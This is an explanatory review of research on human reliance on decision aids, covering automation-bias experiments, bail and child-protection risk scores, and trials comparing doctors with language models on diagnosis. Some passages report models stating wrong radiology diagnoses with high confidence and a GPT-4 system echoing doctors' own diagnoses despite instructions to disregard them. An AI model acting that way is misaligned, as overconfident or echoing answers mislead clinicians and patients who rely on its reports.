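Students who had been told nothing about accuracy still got 19% of the affected samples wrong after the AI was removed, about six times their error rate on the comparison samples. They had noticed that the AI made mistakes, and estimated its error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%. Skitka's students also followed an aid they knew was imperfect.

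The benefit of the warning in this experiment is less clear than it appears from the table. Students told that 20% of the advice was wrong made significantly fewer errors than those told nothing, but only in the second half of the phase with the AI. The differences between groups after the AI was removed could be due to chance. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the risk of error than the accuracy rate, but students told "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those told "80% correct".

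A second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, produced stronger evidence. Half of them read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Those who read it misclassified about 17% of the affected samples while using the AI, compared with about 30% for those who did not. After the AI was removed, the error rates were about 14% and 28%. The overall difference was statistically significant and showed no sign of shrinking when the advice stopped. The third experiment added a group that never used the AI. The warning again reduced errors somewhat, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than those who had always worked alone.

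None of these experiments could have detected much harm from the warnings. The participants were almost always right about the other samples without help, so ignoring the AI did not make them less accurate. Chen's radiologists, by contrast, already rejected most of the AI's useful corrections, and a warning about AI errors might have led them to reject more.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied biases that started with people, whereas Vicente and Matute had built the bias into their AI. Participants judged whether groups of faces were on average more sad or more happy, and they chose "sad" slightly too often. An algorithm trained on their answers chose "sad" even more often. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers became more inclined to choose "sad" themselves, and their bias grew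 more than that of participants who saw other people's answers.

An algorithm can exaggerate a bias by being consistent. If people call an ambiguous group of faces sad 53% of the time, an algorithm that always gives the more common answer will call it sad every time. Training on human judgements can also give an AI the same errors as the people it advises. The people and the AI can then correct fewer of each other's errors, and the AI will confirm more of the people's. However, Glickman and Sharot also found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate algorithm.

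### Doctors who trusted a false classification

An AI's classification can also affect which evidence people collect. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited doctors online for two experiments on an invented disease and an unproven treatment. Each doctor saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

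Both groups responded identically, so the classification was irrelevant to the treatment's effect. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the treatment raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, with 118 doctors, it had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the doctors rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment.

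| | Treatment worked: "high" | Treatment worked: "low" | Treatment useless: "high" | Treatment useless: "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Doctors' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' decisions made the false classification look true. They treated more of the "high" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" group. A doctor who compared the two groups without allowing for treatment would have concluded that the AI was right. On average, the doctors withheld a useful treatment from about ten more "low" patients than "high" patients, so about five fewer of the 30 "low" patients recovered.

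Doctors had some reason to trust the classification. The average doctor in that experiment treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones. With so few patients, recovery rates can easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance, so a doctor who began by believing the AI would not have seen enough patients to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. Vinas and colleagues had not said whether anyone had tested the AI, and they acknowledge that doctors may have been following it as they would an established protocol.

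The ratings of the useless treatment are harder to defend. The average doctor saw about 35 patients with treatment and 25 without, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. In a sample that size, chance could not plausibly make a useless treatment look as effective as the doctors thought. They also rated it almost the same as the treatment that worked. In both experiments 70% of treated patients recovered, so the doctors may have judged the treatment mainly by how many treated patients recovered and paid little attention to those who recovered without it.

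People can make this mistake without an AI, and often believe that a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier experiments with members of the public, without describing the classification as coming from an AI. Neither of the new experiments included doctors who saw no classification. The results therefore show that false labels can mislead doctors, but not that labels from an AI are more misleading than others.

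These simulations show that such errors can happen, including among professionals, but not how often they happen in practice. The doctors might have spotted the problem sooner if they had had patient histories or medical knowledge of the disease to check the AI against. But their task was also easier than real practice because they learned each patient's outcome immediately, while a hospital doctor may wait months to find out whether a treatment worked, or never find out.

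The tumour-cell experiment was closer to ordinary work because it used practising experts, real tissue and a working program. But the experts had no clinical information about the patients, and their time pressure came from a countdown on each image rather than a long queue of cases.

Evidence from working clinicians is scarcer. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024), in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. This could help or harm patients, depending on how good the criteria are.

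## Judges and child-protection workers with risk scores

A judge setting bail has to predict what a defendant will do, and a worker on a child-protection hotline has to predict what will happen to a child. This differs from reading a scan, where the tumour is already there or not. Nobody can make such predictions reliably, so even a good decision aid makes many errors. The usual aid for both judges and hotline workers is a risk score, which uses people's records to estimate how likely a bad outcome is.

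### Formulas and experts

Psychologists were comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas long before courts bought risk-scoring software. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining the facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert weighs them informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues, while in the mechanical method an equation or fixed rule produces the prediction. Paul Meehl reviewed up to 20 comparisons of the two in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

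Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither was substantially better. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, which counts against the idea that meeting a defendant improves a judge's predictions.

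Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A judge who overrides a risk score may know something decisive that is missing from the records, or may be giving too much weight to a detail that predicts little.

Formulas do not always predict much better than people. In one experiment, Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) reproduced this result, but found that algorithms were more accurate than people on three other sets of cases. The gap was larger when participants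 did not learn after each prediction whether they had been right, and judges rarely get that kind of feedback.

### What a jailed defendant would have done

When a judge releases a defendant who then skips court or commits a crime, the mistake goes on record, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have done the same. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The judge's own decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, so nobody can simply count how often judges are wrong.

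D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses small loans to illustrate the problem of missing outcomes. When a loan officer approves an application that the software would have refused, the repayment record shows who was right. When the officer refuses one that the software would have approved, there is no loan and so no repayment record. In bail decisions, the outcome is missing when the judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm would have released.

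*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) dealt with this by comparing lenient and strict judges in New York City. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so both groups saw similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. A strict judge releases 80 of another 100, and 12 of those 80 fail to return to court. The researchers have an algorithm pick the ten defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as jailed. The lenient judge released the other 80, so court records show how many of them failed to return. If only nine did, the algorithm chose the ten additional defendants to jail better than the strict judge did.

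This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but it can test only an algorithm's choice of additional defendants to jail, beyond those the lenient judge jailed. To simulate an algorithm that makes every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. That assumption fails if judges jail people for good reasons that are not in the records.

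In their simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. A judge who accepted more missed hearings to prevent violence or avoid racial disparities would look less accurate than they really were. But the simulated gains included less violent crime and smaller racial disparities, so such aims do not easily explain the judges' worse results.

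The figures describe an algorithm that replaces judges. They don't show what happens when a judge sees its prediction and can ignore it.

### Judges who override a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who received risk scores and recommendations from an algorithm. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data run from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges often overrode it, releasing some high-risk defendants and detaining some low-risk ones.

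A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, however well they choose. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they used a rule that released the 70% with the lowest scores. Judges had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. They measured how misconduct among low-scoring defendants changed from strict judges to lenient ones, and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases them all.

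On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm alone. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than random.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. They had similar politics and years of experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. To see what set them apart, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded information alone. The successful judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so they were probably using something useful that was not in the records. The other judges' decisions were worse than predicted, which suggests that whatever they added was mostly noise.

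The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating risk factors. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for serious violence, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, they rated race and other demographic factors as more important than the successful judges did. The successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, much as radiologists benefited from patient histories that the AI lacked. They also ordered treatment or counselling more often. Such orders may reduce misconduct directly, so part of these judges' advantage may have come from helping defendants rather than from predicting better.

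The extrapolation to jailed defendants is the most uncertain step, but the results were similar when the researchers replaced most of it with upper and lower bounds. Because the study included no judges working without the algorithm, it can't show whether seeing the score made judges better or worse than before, only that most would have done better to follow it more closely.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

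A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did include decisions without the score. In each case, the researchers decided at random whether the judge saw the scores and recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA scores defendants on their age and nine facts about their criminal history, and a fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signature, without payment. Harvard University (2024) reports that a single judge held the hearings, between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

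| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | PSA hidden from judge (943 cases) | PSA shown to judge (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Release | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Release | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Seeing the PSA reduced the judge's disagreement with it from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%. (The 30% that Harvard University gives as the share of recommendations the judge rejected is roughly the rate of disagreement when the judge had not seen them.) If the judge changed decisions only towards the PSA, the judge gave way in just under a fifth of disagreements, about the same share as Chen's radiologists did on prostate scans. The judge became harsher on some defendants and more lenient on others, so the share who had to post cash bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%.

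Randomisation lets us compare errors in the two groups even though many outcomes are missing. The judge can err by releasing someone who then misbehaves, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number, B, would behave if released. Random assignment makes B about the same in both groups.

| Invented figures per 1,000 defendants | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
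|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved | 585 | 600 |
| Released and misbehaved | 155 | 150 |
| Cash bail, but would have behaved | B − 585 | B − 600 |
| Total errors | B − 430 | B − 450 |

In this example the PSA prevents 20 errors, whatever B is. The total number of errors remains unknown, but the difference does not.

In the real data, the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's errors about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept this conclusion in the version published in PNAS in September 2025. The result depends on very few assumptions, one of which is that seeing the PSA in some cases did not change how the judge decided the others. A judge who sees hundreds of scores might start to imitate the formula in those other cases, as Vicente and Matute's students imitated their AI, and the trial would then understate the PSA's influence.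 The researchers cite evidence that this did not happen.

They also asked how the PSA would have done by itself, which randomisation cannot fully settle. In the 943 cases where the judge had not seen the PSA, the judge's decision differed from its recommendation 284 times. The outcome is known for the 195 defendants whom the judge released against the PSA's recommendation, but not for the other 89. Even if the PSA was right about all 89, it made more errors than the judge as long as at least 143 of the 195 avoided the outcome being predicted, such as a new violent crime. That condition is easy to meet for violent crime, because only about 5% of all defendants in the trial went on to commit one. The PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting violent crime, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it.

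Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge and made more errors. The researchers gave it the same facts that the PSA uses but not the rest of the case file, and they tried only one prompt, so the result is weak evidence of what newer models could do with more information.

### Why the two studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues found that an algorithm outperformed most judges, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a Wisconsin judge outperformed the PSA. Much of the conflict comes from how the two studies treat strictness. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of the Wisconsin cases, while the judge, working without it, required cash bail in 25%. When violent crime is rare and an unnecessary bail order counts as much as a missed violent crime, almost any rule stricter than the judge will make more errors. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by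 comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. The PSA might rank defendants by risk better than the Wisconsin judge and still make more errors, because the county set the threshold for cash bail too low for a comparison that counts both errors equally.

The comparison therefore depends on the weight given to each kind of error. For new violent crime, the judge did clearly better than the PSA if an unnecessary bail order was at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those values, the evidence favoured neither. With equal weights, the judge's advantage is clear for violent crime but not for missed court dates, although the introduction to the 2024 version states that the difference is significant for both.

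The Wisconsin trial also followed only one judge. If about a tenth of judges outperform an algorithm, that judge may be one of them. The two studies tested different algorithms and examined different decisions, since a defendant who has to post cash bail may pay it and go home.

The two studies' findings about advice are compatible. A judge who mostly keeps to their own view will gain little from a score, even a good one, as the trial found. Most of the judges in the other city would have done better by following the score more often. The trial offers stronger evidence on whether showing a score helps, because it randomly assigned who saw one, while Angelova and colleagues offer better evidence on how much judges differ.

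### Other reasons to override a score

A judge may also disregard a score for legal or moral reasons other than preventing crime. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing for serious crimes. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter ones to low-scoring defendants, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts have long regarded as less to blame. In a study that counts only reoffending, this leniency would appear as bad overrides. This objection applies less to the study by Angelova and colleagues, because bail judges in their city were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct.

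Judges may also follow recommendations because doing so protects them from blame. Kentucky bail judges already saw risk predictions when, in June 2011, they began to receive a recommendation against money bail for lower-risk defendants. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, an effect that the prediction alone apparently had not had. Albright suggests that judges had less to fear from a mistake because they could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime.

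A risk estimate can make judges less likely to imprison some defendants and more likely to imprison others. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, with or without a risk estimate. With the estimate, the chance that judges would imprison an affluent defendant fell from 59.5% to 44.4%, while the chance for a relatively poor one rose from 45.8% to 61.2%. An average over all the defendants would have shown almost no effect.

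Parole officers' overrides look more successful. Assamidanov and Powell (2023) found in *Striking a Balance* that parolees reoffended less when officers supervised them more closely than the algorithm recommended. But closer supervision may reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so this does not show that the officers had identified people whose risk the algorithm had underestimated.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on judges and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

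### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

None of these studies could establish for certain when a score was wrong about a particular person. A software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came closer to showing this, because the county later discovered that the scores displayed had differed from the ones the software should have calculated.

Workers on the county's hotline decide whether to send someone to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. The tool estimated each child's risk of removal from home and of another report to the hotline, and displayed the highest score for any child in the call. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the screen marked the investigation as "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

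A fault sometimes made the tool read zeros in place of facts from a family's records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

| Calls | Share investigated |
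|---|---|
| All calls, before and after the tool arrived | about 45% |
| Correct score "mandatory", before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score "mandatory", after the tool | 71% |
| Displayed as "mandatory" | 66% |
| Displayed as "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all other calls | about 30% |

The workers considered the tool's scores without simply following them. They investigated about as many calls as before, but more of those calls had high scores. Among calls with displayed scores of 11–15, they investigated those with understated scores about twice as often as the others. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

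The workers could do this because the fault had corrupted the score but not the records. Their job included hearing the caller's account and reading the family's history in the county's database, where they could find facts that the tool had read as zero. All of them had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Skitka's students could check their instruments too, but they were busy with a joystick and had little reason to look unless the aid prompted them.

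De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the tool's lack of explanations may have helped. It displayed only a number. A list of the facts behind that number might have exposed the fault, since a worker could have noticed a zero where the family had a long history. But the list might also have led workers to think they no longer needed to open the records.

The accident is strong evidence that trained people can disregard a wrong score in real work. The workers were not in an experiment that might have made them suspicious, and their decisions affected real children. The accident is much weaker evidence of how much the wrong scores influenced them, because the errors were not random. Families whose scores came out too low tended to have more in their records than other families with the same displayed score. Workers who read those records would have investigated these families more often than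 the others, even if the low score had deterred them in some cases. Measuring the effect of the wrong scores would have required a comparison with similar calls where the correct score was displayed.

The evidence is also less reassuring about scores that were too high. Workers investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had mistakenly marked as mandatory, and outside the highest range they showed little sign of noticing overstated scores. Many of those 57% may have deserved an investigation anyway, since a call with a correct score of 17 is still high-risk. Workers also needed a supervisor's approval to close a call marked as mandatory, so some may have gone along with the tool to save trouble. Most of the errors were small, which limits the harm they could have done.

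Even a correct score, meaning the one the tool should have displayed, can be wrong about the child. The best independent check is what investigators found. In the 11–15 range, more than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers seem to have been right to worry about them. After the tool was introduced, the share of investigations that ended without services fell from 63% to 56%. This suggests that workers chose cases better with the tool than without it, though other changes may have contributed. Calls that nobody investigated have no such outcome, so it is impossible to count the mistakes among them, as with jailed defendants.

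Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later re-examined the same fault and also found that decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments, but that workers did not follow it blindly. Neither analysis can show whether people hired after August 2016 would do as well, since they may never have had to judge a call from the records alone.

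## Doctors and language models reading the same patient file

A language model, unlike the risk tool in Allegheny County, can read anything written in a person's file. For a patient, that includes nurses' notes, test results and other doctors' opinions. Researchers can therefore give a doctor and a model the same text and compare their diagnoses.

### Emergency patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, April 2026) compared models from OpenAI's o1 series with doctors in six experiments. Five used written cases from medical teaching or earlier studies. The sixth used the records of 76 patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

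The researchers looked at each patient's record at three stages: the nurse's first assessment of how urgent the case was (triage), the emergency doctor's examination, and admission to a ward or intensive care unit. At each stage, o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing their source. They counted a list as successful if it included the patient's final diagnosis or one very close to it.

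| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor | Extra patients o1 got right, compared with the first doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 9 |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% | 8 |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 2 |

At triage, one doctor missed the diagnosis in 45% of patients, the other in 50%, and the model in 33%. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission.

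One reason the gap narrowed may be that the later files contained other doctors' conclusions. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists what the readers saw at each stage. By the time of admission, the file included the emergency doctor's reasoning and the admitting doctor's assessment and plan, so any reader could often have found the diagnosis by agreeing with one of those doctors. The triage stage is a better test of the readers' own judgment, although the nurse had already recorded a presumptive diagnosis by then.

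The researchers used software to put every list in the same format to hide its source. One scorer said "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. But when the first scorer did guess, on 16.4% of the lists, the guess was nearly always right (15.2% of all the lists). Recognising these lists could have biased the scores slightly in either direction.

The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because every patient was ill enough to be admitted and the scoring did not penalize a list for wrong entries. A model that flagged serious disease in everyone might do well on these patients but lead to needless tests for many people with minor complaints.

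Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* quotes several outside researchers. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the experiment tested second opinions from text, not decisions about patients in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that the paper does not analyse which patients the model fails on. The paper also does not report how often the doctors were right when the model was wrong. At triage, o1 failed on 25 patients. If its errors were independent of the first doctor's, that doctor would have been right about 14 of them, and always choosing the better of their two lists would have given much better results than o1 alone.

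OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it with newer models. Brodeur and colleagues expect the newer models to do at least as well but didn't test them.

### When the right answer is not at the top

The scoring gave full marks to a list that contained the right diagnosis anywhere. On 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, o1-preview, an early version of o1, listed the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time but put it first only 52% of the time. In one case, the patient was infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model named anthrax of the skin as the most likely diagnosis and listed the right infection third, which earned full marks. This list would help a doctor who tested for several infections, but one who acted only on the first suggestion would pursue the wrong disease.

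A newer model can also do worse than an older one on some cases. In a comparison on 70 of the journal's cases, o1-preview gave a better list than GPT-4 on 17 and a worse one on five. A doctor who has learned which cases one version handles badly may therefore have to learn again after an update.

In another experiment, o1-preview was much more clearly ahead of doctors in documenting its reasoning than in thinking of dangerous diseases. The experiment scored how well doctors and models explained their reasoning on 20 teaching cases. The model earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups, while attending physicians earned one on 28 of 80. It did not include significantly more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but that comparison used only 18 cases, which may have been too few to detect a moderate advantage.

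Brodeur and colleagues also compared practitioners' and models' estimates of how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The estimates from the 553 doctors and other practitioners varied much more than the models'. A patient's chance of getting a badly wrong estimate may therefore depend heavily on which doctor they see, whereas a model is more likely to repeat the same error across patients.

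epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarises a less favourable study of 21 models, by Rao and colleagues at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. The models did relatively well on final diagnoses and treatment but consistently badly on lists of possible diagnoses. This seems to contradict the Boston results, but the two may be compatible. A list can contain the right answer and still leave out other diseases that a careful doctor would want to exclude.

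### Confident mistakes on radiology images

Accuracy counts a confident wrong answer the same as a wrong guess. In 2026, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India used a scoring rule that distinguishes them, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The lab tested 16 models, several of them much newer than o1, and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The models and radiologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know". A right answer given with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer given with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

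The maximum was 2,000 points, or 10 per case. The table shows two invented readers who give every diagnosis with full confidence.

| Invented reader | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy over all cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 1,200 − 800 = 400 |
| Declines when unsure | 120 | 20 | 60 | 60% | 1,200 − 200 = 1,000 |

Both readers have the same accuracy because each diagnoses 120 of the 200 cases correctly. The first reader diagnoses every case, so 60% of its diagnoses are right, and nothing distinguishes its 80 mistakes from its correct answers. The second reader flags 60 cases for someone else to review instead of diagnosing them, and 86% of the diagnoses it does make are right.

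When only accuracy counts, a guess can raise a reader's score but never lower it. Under the lab's rule, a guess with a chance *p* of being right and *s* points at stake adds *s* × (2*p* − 1) points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above 50%. A weakness of the rule is that a reader who is 60% sure scores highest, on average, by claiming to be certain. The rule therefore rewards readers for knowing when they are more likely right than wrong, but not for reporting exactly how sure they are.

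The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. Several leading models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and the lab's researchers say several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Models trained specifically for medicine tried to answer almost every case and were often wrong. A doctor using such a model can't rely on its stated confidence to decide which diagnoses to check.

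The models' accuracy had been improving quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the lab's first version of the test in September 2025, when radiologists were right on 83% of cases and the best model on about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainee radiologists. The lab had chosen complex cases that radiologists often struggle with, so these figures don't measure accuracy on routine scans.

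The radiologists' lead is consistent with the Boston experiment because the tasks were different. The radiologists were reading images, as they do every day, while the Boston doctors were using other people's notes to judge patients they had never met and could not examine or question. The notes also suited the models, because someone had already looked at the patient and the scans and written down the findings.

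### Giving doctors access to ChatGPT

Doctors in these comparisons worked without the model's advice, but *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of making it available. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half, chosen at random, could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

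The doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Their median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

Goh and colleagues recovered transcripts from 22 of the 25 doctors who had access to ChatGPT, and all 22 had used it. They suggest that the doctors may have asked it less effective questions. The researchers had refined their own prompt for the test of GPT-4 alone, but gave the doctors no training. The scores cannot show whether a doctor rejected a good suggestion, as Chen's radiologists often did with prostate scans, or never obtained one.

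The scoring may also make the doctors' mistakes look more serious than they were. Only four of the rubric's 19 points are for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 are for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the evidence for and against them, and blank answers get no points. A model can fill in every box in seconds, whereas the doctors spent about nine minutes on a typical case. Some of the gap between 74% and 92% may reflect doctors who reached the right diagnosis but wrote down less of their reasoning.

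### A system built for working together

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, using the same six cases and rubric. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The system then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a short criticism of each diagnosis, and invited the doctor to discuss it.

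The trial ran in the winter of 2024–25 with 70 doctors. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to one of two orders of work. In one, 43 doctors wrote their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the model's. In the other, 27 doctors saw the model's analysis from the start. The doctors averaged 75% before any advice, 82% with the model's analysis as a second opinion, and 85% when they saw it first. The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract, but 87% according to its results section.

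In the second-opinion group, the researchers compared each doctor's answers on the four points covering the final diagnosis and next steps, before and after advice.

| Effect of the model's second opinion | Cases | Total points gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Score rose | 52 | +102 |
| Score fell | 12 | −13 |
| Score did not change | 83 | 0 |

The helpful changes were larger and far more numerous than the harmful ones, but advice made the answer worse in about one case in 12. The gains may not all come from the model, because these doctors also had a second chance to review the case and add anything they had left out. The trial had no group that reviewed its answers without advice.

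The model's diagnoses also shifted toward the doctor's. Everett and colleagues compared the doctors' and the model's lists in a random sample of 58 cases. In the second-opinion group, the model was instructed to disregard the doctor's answer, but its list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% in the group where the model went first.

A doctor who sees their own diagnosis on the model's list may take it as independent support, even when the model has partly copied it from the doctor. The trial did not measure how often this strengthened a wrong answer, but false confirmation was possible. At least 96% of doctors in each group said that seeing the recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

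Some of the model's own errors were simpler. In a response to one doctor, it classified a temperature of 99.6 °F as a fever, although the usual threshold is 100.4 °F, and it changed this when the doctor objected. It also gave different doctors different diagnoses for the same case. In 10% of second-opinion cases, it left out the table comparing the two analyses.

### What changed between the two trials

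Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their system's design rather than to a better underlying model. Neither a stronger model nor weaker doctors is a likely explanation, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, as did doctors without it.

The order of work also seems to explain little of it. Doctors scored higher with either order than they did unaided, and the three-point difference between the orders could be due to chance. However, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Giving their own reading first did not help Agarwal's radiologists either.

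Training and experience are harder to rule out. A facilitator showed Everett's doctors how to paste the whole case into the system, while Goh's doctors could use ChatGPT however they liked. About 39% of Everett's doctors used generative AI every week, compared with 16% of Goh's. The special instructions also made the system produce the diagnoses, evidence and next steps that the rubric rewarded. But better form-filling cannot be the whole explanation, because scores for the final diagnosis and next steps also rose.

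The results may also differ less than they appear to. Goh's confidence interval extends to a gain of eight points, so it includes the 6.8-point gain that Everett measured for a second opinion, but not the 9.9-point gain when the model went first. Researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to the purpose-built system or ordinary ChatGPT within the same trial to learn how much the special instructions contributed.

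### A patient with chest pain

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, recorded what 50 doctors thought before and after they saw GPT-4's advice. The doctors watched an actor describe feeling tired and short of breath after a walk, and looked at an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They answered four multiple-choice questions on urgency, risk and treatment. The researchers then showed them an answer from GPT-4 for the first two questions, and let them ask GPT-4 their own questions for the other two.

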